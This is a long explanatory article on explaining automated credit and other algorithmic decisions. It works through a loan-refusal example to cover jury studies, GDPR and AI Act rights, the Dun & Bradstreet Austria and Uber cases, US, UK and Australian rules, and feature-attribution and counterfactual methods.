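An organisation can follow these steps only if it can get at the information. The Australian Government's AI impact assessment tool, which agencies use to assess a proposed use of AI, has a section on transparency and explainability. The guidance for that section asks agencies to consider whether they have access to:

- their own inputs to the system
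- the logic behind an individual output
- the model and the sources of its data
- information on which features contributed to the output
- automatic records of events
- risk management measures, including known limits such as error rates

These are good questions to ask before buying a system, because a lender whose vendor kept the formula secret could send the applicant little more than the original notice, however well its staff wrote. The guidance also suggests that agencies set a time for providing explanations and check whether any law requires them to give reasons.

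It then sets out four principles for a good explanation. The explanation should be contrastive, making clear why the system produced one result instead of another. It should be selective, focusing on the factors that mattered most. It should also suit what the audience already understands and generalise to similar cases, so that people can predict what the system will do.

The explanation for the applicant's refusal depends on the comparison. Someone with fewer debts would have got the loan, and her figure of 45% explains that difference. She would also have got it herself a week earlier, and the change in the pass mark explains that. A lender that gave only the first explanation would still formally satisfy the principle.

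A selective explanation can also make it harder to generalise correctly. If the lender mentioned only her debts, the applicant might tell a friend who spends 25% of his income on debt that he was bound to get a loan. But if he had just started a new job and had missed one payment, he would score 570 and the lender would refuse him. The letter briefly mentions the other two factors partly to prevent this mistake.

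### When people want an explanation

The ICO and the Turing Institute based their guidance partly on two citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who hear evidence and then deliberate. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe how the juries were designed in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. In February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry each spent five days considering this trade-off. The organisers chose them to resemble the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and tried to match the range of views on automation in a national survey.

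The jurors heard from expert witnesses, including one who argued for accuracy and one for explanations. They then chose between three imaginary AI systems for each of four uses. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), the systems were 75% accurate with a full explanation, 85% accurate with a partial one, and 95% accurate with none. The 36 jurors voted as follows.

| Use of AI | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
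|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job candidates | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical cases, jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy over explanations. In the other two, most kept at least a partial explanation. They reasoned that an explanation could help a rejected candidate challenge the decision or learn how to do better, and that it might show there had been no bias. A patient, however, can do little about the biology behind a diagnosis. The jurors weren't asked about loan refusals, but by this reasoning they would probably have wanted an explanation for one, since people can correct their records and pay off debts.

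One juror said of the kidney case, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." This is a fair point about a patient who gets a kidney, but a patient the system passed over might want to know much more.

In the recruitment case, the Manchester jury's votes divided equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one. Because similar people who had heard the same evidence voted so differently, the exact proportions don't mean much. The evidence for a contrast between medicine and the other uses is much stronger.

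The choice was also artificial. The organisers made jurors give up accuracy to get explanations because they wanted to see how much the jurors valued each. The ICO acknowledges that some experts reject this trade-off because there are ways to explain highly accurate systems. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports research with a similar premise. Participants read that more accurate systems are often less explainable, then used a slider to trade accuracy against explainability for five applications. Results like these are evidence of what people would choose if they couldn't have both, but the loan applicant can, because her lender's rule is already fully explainable.

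### Whether explanations make decisions seem fairer

The juries discussed what explanations other people should receive, while *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) tested how people reacted to explanations of results that affected them. In a laboratory, 71 people worked in 23 groups, and each group divided a set of goods using an algorithm designed to produce fair shares. The interface explained the algorithm's standards of fairness and showed how each person's stated preferences had led to their share. It then let the group discuss the result and change it.

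Explaining the standards alone did not make the algorithm's division of the goods seem fairer. Showing people how their inputs had led to the result raised perceived fairness for some and lowered it for others. Letting the groups change the division raised perceived fairness for everyone. People could see what the algorithm had been unable to take into account and redistribute the goods to suit themselves.

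Someone who understands a division better may find a good reason to dislike it, so the mixed result does not mean that explanation failed. If the loan applicant learned that she would have passed a week earlier, she would be better informed and might well think the refusal less fair than before.

The finding about control is harder to apply to a lender, which can't let applicants approve their own loans. But Lee and colleagues count the ability to appeal as a form of control over outcomes, and a lender can offer that. Their groups saw the explanations before they changed anything, so the experiment can't show whether control would work as well without explanations. An applicant who didn't know about the 45% would have little to base an appeal on.

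Other experiments suggest that people value a way to challenge a decision more than assurances about how an organisation made it. In a survey that varied the details of invented company decisions, notices and impact statements generally didn't make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate, but robust governance such as an appeal process could. Decisions with good outcomes seemed more legitimate than those with bad ones. In a separate online experiment, people rated an algorithm as fairer when it predicted in their favour, and this effect was larger than that of being told the algorithm was very biased against particular groups. A lender that surveyed only its successful applicants might therefore get high ratings for almost any explanation letter.

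Human involvement also matters to people. *Legit or Not?* (Sanchez Velez, 2025), a master's-level experiment with 164 participants, found that automated decisions by Dutch local government seemed less legitimate when the task was complex and when no human oversaw them. The study was small, and participants only read short descriptions of the decisions. But it suggests that a lender could be tempted to mention a loan officer to make its refusals more acceptable, whether or not the officer had done anything useful.

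### Understanding and satisfaction

None of these studies measured whether people understood a decision. The juries recorded preferences, and the experiments recorded how fair or legitimate a decision seemed. Those results are useful, but a lender could improve them with a warmer tone, a mention of human review or a higher approval rate and still leave applicants just as confused about why it refused them. Data scientists at the 2019 industry discussions said an explanation must truthfully justify a decision to help people challenge it or change their behaviour. They also said an organisation shouldn't misrepresent its reasons to appease someone.

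The lender could test understanding by giving volunteers the applicant's documents with either the old notice or the new letter, and asking them to name the main reason for the refusal. It could then describe a second applicant, such as the friend with the new job, and ask whether he would get a loan. To find out whether the letter helps people challenge a decision, it could put a wrong figure in some of the letters, such as 54% instead of 45%, and count how many volunteers noticed and knew what to do about it. It should ask separately how satisfied they were, and compare the answers. If a volunteer liked the letter but thought another year in the job would have been enough, the lender would know which sentence to rewrite.

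## Legal duties to explain a decision

The letter the lender could send its applicant contains more than most laws require. The explanation she could legally demand depends on where she lives and, in some places, on how much of the decision the loan officer actually made.

### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to organisations that handle personal data since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person give their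 view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

An EU lender that scores applicants automatically owes them information at two points. The first is when it collects their data. Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to tell them that it makes automated decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences. Article 14 requires the same when the data come from elsewhere, such as a credit bureau. The lender hasn't yet scored the applicant at that stage, so it can explain only how the scoring works in general.

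After the refusal, the applicant can use Article 15 to ask about her own case. The lender normally has a month to reply. It must also give her a copy of her personal data, which would include the 45%, the 20 months, the missed payment and the score of 510.

These rights help only people who know about them. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

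The preamble also refers to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision". But a preamble isn't binding, and those words don't appear in the articles, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether the right existed. The EU's highest court settled the question in February 2025.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose from a mobile operator's refusal to give a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret excused it from giving CK more information than she already had. An Austrian court ruled against the company in October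 2019.

By then CK had received a score and a statement that the company had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. This information was misleading, because the score suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found the opposite. The company provided nothing more after losing, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK went back to court, and the Vienna judges asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

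An expert advising the Vienna court said that CK would need the data the company had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and of its result, but it didn't adopt the list. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, because its main purpose is to let her contest the decision.

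An explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A score alone is also insufficient because it doesn't show how it was reached. An organisation cannot use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. The judges suggested that a national court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell the person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

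The lender could meet this standard with a few sentences from its letter that give the applicant's figures, the fact that her debt payments counted most, the pass mark of 600 and the 22.5% at which she would have reached it. Sending only the scoring rule would be riskier. The rule is simple, unlike the complex formulas the judges objected to, but many people would still struggle to see from it why the lender had refused them.

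The judgment uses "procedure" to mean the steps by which the company turned CK's data into a result, so explaining the procedure provides outcome transparency rather than process transparency. The judgment does not oblige a lender to tell an applicant who raised the pass mark, or on what evidence. A data protection authority could find out, because Article 58 lets it demand any information it needs for its work. The applicant therefore has a direct right to an explanation of the outcome, but has to rely on a regulator for most of the process behind it.

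### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would compromise a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that considers some of the information secret must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and may order full or partial disclosure. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list.

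The company can't decide the matter itself, but it may still win. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The exact weights in a credit model could well qualify. However, the preamble to the GDPR says that protecting secrets shouldn't result in the company withholding all information.

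A person can often get a useful explanation without seeing the confidential details of the scoring system. In the example of the vendor that doubled the penalty for a missed payment from 30 points to 60 and left the pass mark at 500, the applicant would have scored 480, or 540 without the missed payment. The lender could tell her that she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed a payment, while the vendor kept the formula and the size of the penalty confidential. She would then know what to check in her credit record. If she wanted to argue that 60 points was too harsh, she would need the number, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether she could have it.

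In an earlier case, from 2023, about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the same court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. A credit bureau therefore can't avoid the duty to explain by saying the lender made the final decision. According to PPC Land, a German court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations.

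The weakness of this system is that it is slow. CK waited more than five years after her first victory in court to learn what the company owed her, and few people would go to that trouble over a phone contract. The benefit goes mostly to people who come later. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes one such case, in which an Austrian court in May 2025 gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

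### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer makes a decision about a person on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand that the deployer give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

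Article 86 covers all the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, except safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply.

The right can cover a decision made by a person who has read a system's output, because that decision can still be "on the basis of" the output. The lender would have to tell the applicant that the system had produced the 510 and recommended refusal, that a loan officer had confirmed the recommendation without rechecking her documents, and that her debt payments were the main reason. The explanation would also have to say that the officer spent a minute on the case, because otherwise the applicant couldn't understand the system's part in the decision.

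Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so a person facing a fully automated decision would normally use the GDPR instead. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this and the article's restriction to high-risk systems may limit its practical effect. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, is more hopeful. It insists in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The AlgoSoc commentary is right about fully automated decisions, but where a person had a real part in the decision, Article 86 could be the only general EU right to an explanation of what the system contributed.

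Even then, the Act might not help the loan applicant, because her lender's rule may be too simple to meet its definition of AI. The GDPR applies no matter how simple the rule is.

The date Article 86 takes effect is hard to establish. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the summer's amendments didn't change it. For Annex III systems, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so, read on its own, it has applied since August 2026.

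A lender could make two arguments against this reading. The rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so it could say that no such system is legally high-risk yet. It could also cite the amended Article 111. Under that article, if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply.

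The lender's arguments seem stronger, especially the second, though an applicant could fairly reply that lawmakers postponed many provisions by name and would have named Article 86 if they had wanted to postpone it. A person refused a loan in 2026 should probably rely on the GDPR. After December 2027, Article 111 could still protect a lender that kept its old system without a significant change in design, and it is doubtful whether moving a pass mark from 500 to 600 would count as one.

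Article 26(11) also requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when those systems are used to make or assist decisions about them. This duty is in the postponed part of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists it as having a grace period. Even if Article 86 already applies, people may therefore have a right to an explanation while no one has a duty under the Act to tell them that a high-risk system is being used.

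### The Uber fine

The largest recent test of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber to France's data protection regulator on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch regulator took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000, the second-largest so far under the GDPR.

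The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers needed an account to earn through Uber, and Uber's software suspended accounts when it detected possible fraud. Signs of fraud could include taking an unnecessary detour that increased the fare, or accepting trips without intending to complete them. The Dutch authority found that drivers with low customer ratings also faced automatic suspension and, if the ratings stayed low, permanent deactivation.

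The authority found that Uber had breached Article 22 by making significant decisions by fully automated means. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's summary, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decision-making. The authority also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. Newman (2026), in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations*, reports that drivers hadn't received enough information about the reasons for their deactivations to understand and challenge them.

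Real human review might have avoided both breaches, because the duty to explain a system's logic applies mainly to decisions that no human has really made. Better notices would have left the first breach in place, since a driver who knew exactly why the software had suspended him would still have lost his income without anyone considering his case.

Uber has appealed the decision. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

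The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and it leaves out the suspensions for suspected fraud, which were a large part of the case. The claim about permanent deactivation is more important because it directly contradicts the authority's finding. Reports of Uber's position also differ. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports Uber as saying it "no longer" uses automated systems alone to deactivate accounts permanently, which would imply that it once did. An event log recording who reviewed each case, when, and what they looked at would be the best evidence for either side.

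The fine reflects Uber's size more than the number of drivers. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's 2025 turnover was about €44.5 billion, which put the maximum near €1.78 billion. The authority imposed less than half of that, according to PPC Land. Uber can still argue that 126 drivers don't justify such a sum, and the authority can answer that a smaller fine would hardly deter a company that large.

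No court had made a final decision by October, and Newman expects the appeals to take several years. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under challenge. Even if upheld, the fine won't compensate the drivers. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped them seek data about the decisions, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

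### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Act applies whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses the application, the notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

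The lender has to give its principal reasons. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to use either of two common evasions, telling the applicant that she didn't meet the lender's internal standards or that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender's original one-sentence notice used almost exactly the second.

A sufficient statement of reasons could still be short. The regulation's sample form includes phrases such as "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "length of employment". According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The applicant might therefore receive only three reasons: her debts, her time in the job and her missed payment. She wouldn't learn that the lender had used a figure of 45%, that she needed 600 points, or that 22.5% would have been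 low enough.

She could find some mistakes by checking her credit report. Because the lender used her credit record, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would require it to name the credit bureau and tell her she can get a free copy of her report and dispute anything inaccurate. If the missed payment belonged to someone else, she could discover that there. The 45% would be harder to check if the lender had calculated it from her payslips.

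US law requires less detailed explanations than the GDPR, but more people receive them. A US lender must give a rejected applicant its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, even if an officer signed the refusal, so she doesn't need to know her rights beforehand. Under the GDPR, an applicant can get a fuller explanation, but she has to ask for it, and the lender may argue that it doesn't owe her one because a human made the decision.

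The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. In 2022 it stated that a lender can't use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender can't tick the nearest phrase on the sample form if that phrase doesn't reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether a circular is still in effect before relying on it. The duty to give specific principal reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it applies whether or not the circulars are in effect.

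US law may also broaden at the state level. Rijo reports that California's duties on businesses that use automated decision-making technology begin on 1 January 2027.

### The UK and Australia

The UK has relaxed the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions. Since February 2026, when changes made by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect, organisations have been able to make most significant automated decisions without showing that a contract, a law or the person's consent allows it. They must instead provide safeguards by giving the person information about the decision and letting her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

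The change makes little difference to the loan applicant, because an EU lender could usually have relied on the contract exception and would then have owed her similar safeguards. It matters more to organisations that had no such exception. A lender could still unexpectedly fall under the stricter rules for health data if it used an AI agent to read applicants' bank statements and the agent took payments to a doctor into account.

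UK law has also kept the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account when they interpret this right, but they don't have to follow the judgment because it came after the UK left the EU.

The EU may loosen Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that an organisation can automate a decision even if a human could have made it. PPC Land suggests that the case against Uber would have been different under that text.

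Australia has chosen a much lighter duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies where they have arranged for a computer program "to make or inform" decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests, according to *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), a notice from the country's privacy regulator, the OAIC. The policy must cover the kinds of personal information the programs use and the kinds of decisions involved, and distinguish decisions a program makes alone from those in which it plays a substantial and direct part.

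An Australian lender could comply by writing that it uses data on income, debts, employment and repayments to help decide loan applications. Applicants could read this before applying, and it would be true for all of them. It wouldn't tell a particular applicant why the lender refused her, so it is more like an entry in a public register than an explanation of a decision.

The Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 is a separate measure. Australia has particular reason to want safeguards as well as disclosure after Robodebt, a government scheme that used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments people didn't owe. But the bill is not yet law, so the applicant would have to rely on the privacy policy and any older laws that cover her case.

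### When a person signs off the machine's recommendation

The lender might argue that the loan officer's confirmation made the refusal a human decision, in which case much of the GDPR's protection would not apply.

The argument would probably fail. European data protection authorities have held since 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", as Rijo explains. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. Draft guidance from the Dutch authority adds that reviewers must actually overrule the system when the case warrants it. The test in UK law is also whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and organisations have to consider how far profiling produced the decision. An officer who had a minute and didn't look at the applicant's documents did little more than pass on the system's result.

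Now suppose a different officer spends 20 minutes on the file. She is allowed to approve loans to people who score below 600. She checks the 45% against the payslips, looks at when each debt ends, considers whether the missed payment had a good explanation, and then refuses the loan. This is a human decision, even though she began with the score and agreed with it.

These two officers can be difficult to tell apart by their results alone. If officers confirm 98 of every 100 refusals, they may be approving whatever appears on the screen, or the system may be right 98 times. Their access to the documents and the time they spend on each file are better evidence. The lender could also test them by including some practice files with an obvious mistake, such as a repaid loan listed as still owed, and counting how many officers notice.

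With the second officer, Article 22 no longer applies, so the lender generally has no GDPR duty to explain the system's logic. The applicant can still get a copy of her data, including the score, and have errors corrected, but she may not be entitled to an explanation of how the 45% became a score of 510. In the UK, she would also lose the new safeguards for automated decisions.

Other duties apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. A US lender would have to give the same specific reasons either way. The Australian duty covers programs that only inform a decision, and Article 86 of the AI Act, once it takes effect, will cover decisions a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. If the score came from a credit bureau and the officer drew strongly on it, the GDPR right may still apply under the SCHUFA judgment. The bureau would then owe the explanation, because its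 score would itself count as the automated decision.

The American rule seems preferable to reducing the duties when someone has properly considered a case, because a person who has lost a loan needs to know why, whoever or whatever made the decision. The reduction has some logic, since the main danger Article 22 addresses is a machine deciding alone, and a careful officer removes that danger. But the officer can also give reasons more easily than a machine can, and a lender that relies on careful officers could end up treating applicants better while owing them less of an explanation.

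Even a clear right to an explanation may take a long time to enforce. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that large language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. European data protection authorities warned in July 2026 that they were also under strain from a rise in complaints caused partly by AI. Most people will probably get only the organisation's initial explanation in time to use it.

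| Rule | What triggers it | What the person can get | If a human genuinely decides | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | An organisation obtains personal data for significant, fully automated decisions | General information about the logic and likely consequences | The duty to explain the logic generally lapses | Complaint to the data protection authority, or court action |
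| GDPR, Article 15 | The person asks | Her data, and an explanation of the procedure and principles applied to them | She can still get her data, but generally not the logic | As above |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant, fully automated decision | Human intervention, and a chance to give her view and contest the result | Lapses | As above |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person asks about a significant decision based on output from a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Still applies | Complaint to the market surveillance authority |
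| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit | The specific principal reasons | Still applies | Lawsuit for damages, or action by a regulator |
| UK rules since February 2026 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, human intervention, and a chance to contest it | The safeguards lapse | Complaint to the Information Commission, or court action |
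| Australian Privacy Act, from 10 December 2026 | An organisation uses a program to make or inform significant decisions | A general description in the privacy policy | Still applies | Complaint to the privacy regulator |

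## How reasons are drawn from a model

When a law requires a lender to give reasons, staff have to get them from the model. They can work them out quickly by hand if the model is the lender's scoring rule. If the model combines thousands of small calculations, they need a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. In both cases, the explanation should be faithful, meaning that it names what actually determined the output.

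### Models that people can read

The lender's rule is readable because each input has the same effect on everyone. Each additional percentage point of debt payments lowers the score by 4 points, whether the applicant starts from 10% or 45%, and a missed payment takes off 30 points however long she has been in her job. No effect changes direction, so paying off debt can never lower her score. The only exception to this regularity is visible in the rule: job points stop increasing after 60 months.

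Reasons take other forms in other readable models. In a decision tree, the reason for a result is the path the application took through the tree's questions. If a tree refused everyone who spent more than 40% of income on debt and had also missed a payment, the reason for a refusal would be the combination of the two. Ranking them would make no sense, because removing either one would get the applicant her loan. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. The curve for debt can then get steeper at high levels, and a reader can still see how much debt counted against the applicant.

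A readable model can be less accurate than one that is harder to read. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared credit models on 6,517 test applications, 1,422 of which had ended in default. Logistic regression, the readable model, missed 473 of the defaulters and wrongly flagged 570 people who had repaid. A random forest missed 370 and wrongly flagged 44. The researchers' own system, which uses a small neural network to combine five other models, missed 364 and wrongly flagged 40.

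Moving from logistic regression to the forest would therefore spare more than 500 good borrowers a wrongful refusal, which is a serious argument for the less readable model. The combined system catches six more defaulters than the forest, which hardly seems worth the extra difficulty of explaining it. Pratama and Tseng didn't test a more flexible readable model, such as a generalised additive one, so their figures may exaggerate how much accuracy lenders lose by using a readable model. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can interpret directly.

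### Contributions depend on the comparison

The usual way to turn a score into reasons is to calculate feature contributions, the number of points each of the applicant's figures adds or subtracts compared with another person's. The contributions depend on who that person is. One possible comparison is the typical approved applicant, who might spend 25% of income on debt, have 40 months in the same job and have no missed payments. Another is someone who only just passes, who might spend 40% of income on debt, have 60 months in the same job and have no missed payments.

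| Factor | Refused applicant | Typical approved applicant | Points she loses | Applicant who just passes | Points she loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 45% | 25% | 80 | 40% | 20 |
| Time in job | 20 months | 40 months | 20 | 60 months | 40 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Score | 510 | 640 | 130 in total | 600 | 90 in total |

Debts are the main reason for a refused applicant's result when she is compared with the typical approved applicant. When she is compared with someone who just passes, her short time in the job matters most and her debts matter least. Both calculations use the same model, figures and score, and both sets of contributions add up correctly.

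In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard it as normal for the reasons to vary with the comparison used, because different comparisons answer different questions. They see a fault only when someone conceals the comparison or presents the result as the only correct one. The official commentary on US credit rules also allows different comparisons. Lenders may compare an applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants, so two lenders could follow the rules and give the same person different principal reasons.

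For a refusal letter, the typical approved applicant seems the better comparison, because most people want to know how they differ from those who get loans. The choice of a single borderline applicant is arbitrary. Someone else could reach exactly 600 with 30% of income going on debt, 20 months in the job and no missed payments, and compared with that person, the refused applicant would lose no points for her time in the job.

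The lender should choose its comparison before it sees any applications and record the choice in the process log. Otherwise it could pick whichever comparison produced the least awkward reason. For example, if it feared complaints from parents returning to work, it could compare each of them with an approved applicant who had also just started a job, and their letters would no longer give time in the job as a reason.

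### Shapley values

Contributions are easy to calculate here because the factors don't interact. When they do, the effect of one factor depends on which others have already changed. Lloyd Shapley published a solution to a similar problem in 1953, on how to divide the proceeds of a game fairly among players who had cooperated. Applied to a model, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φ(i) = sum, over every group S that excludes i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

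Here n is the number of features and |S| is the number in the group S. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison's. The second bracket therefore measures how much the output changes when feature i switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket is a weight, the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S switch before i does. The Shapley value is the average effect of switching feature i over all orders.

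The order makes no difference for the lender's score. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) gives a shortcut for linear models: multiply each weight by the feature's distance from its average. Using the typical approved applicant instead of the average, debt contributes −4 × (45 − 25), or −80 points, as in the table.

Order does matter for the decision itself, because a refusal happens at one particular step. Start with the typical approved applicant's 640 and switch the figures to the refused applicant's one at a time:

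- If debt switches first, the score falls to 560 and the lender refuses.
- If time in the job or the missed payment switches first, the score is 620 or 610, which still passes. If debt comes next, it causes the refusal.
- If both of the others switch before debt, the score falls to 590. Whichever of the two came second causes the refusal.

Three factors can switch in six orders. Debt causes the refusal in four of them, and the other two factors cause it in one each, so the Shapley values for the decision are two-thirds, one-sixth and one-sixth. The missed payment takes more points from her score than her time in the job does, but the two count equally towards the refusal. If she is compared with the applicant who just passes, any single switch causes a refusal, so each factor gets one-third. A lender that reports contributions must therefore say whether they explain the score or the decision.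 Sarpong and Commey put this requirement near the start of their ten-item checklist for reporting such results.

The number of possible groups of features doubles with each new feature, so three features make 8 groups and the 17 in Pratama and Tseng's system make 131,072. SHAP, the most common software for calculating Shapley values, usually estimates the values from a sample of the groups. TreeSHAP, a version for models built from decision trees, can calculate them exactly and quickly.

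Choosing a replacement value for a feature that hasn't switched yet is harder. If the software draws values from other applicants at random, it may test the model on a 20-year-old who has held a job for 15 years. No such person appeared in the training data, so the model's output means little. The software can instead draw only values that fit the person's other details, but these are hard to estimate, and the result may credit an input the model never uses because it is correlated with one the model does use. For data in tables, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting results from the random method by default and discussing the other method where features are closely related.

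### Counterfactual explanations

Instead of dividing up the blame, a lender can tell the applicant what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it and learn what they could change, without the organisation having to disclose its model. The method searches for the altered application x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

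λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the altered application's score, f(x′), is from the desired score, y′, here 600. The second part, d(x, x′), measures how much the application had to change. The search raises the weight λ until the score is close enough to the desired one. The result is roughly the smallest change that would have produced a different decision.

At least two changes would bring the applicant to exactly 600. She passes if her debt payments fall to 22.5% of her income, or if they fall to 30% and she has no missed payment. Both changes add 90 points, so the scoring rule doesn't determine which is smaller. That depends on how the lender weighs a missed payment against debt. The first change is smaller if a missed payment counts as more than 7.5 percentage points of debt, and the second is smaller if it counts as less.

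Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies between people, measured as the median distance from the feature's median. This would probably fail for the lender's missed payments. If more than half of applicants have none, the median distance is zero and can't be used as a divisor. Someone then has to choose another scale, and that choice also belongs in the process log.

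A better way to choose between the changes is to ask which the applicant could make. She can't undo a payment she really missed, so the letter is right to tell her to get her debt payments down to 22.5% of her income. Even that may be unrealistic. If she earns £2,000 a month, she would have to cut her monthly debt payments from £900 to £450, or keep them the same and earn £4,000. A lender that knows few people can halve their payments shouldn't present the figure as advice.

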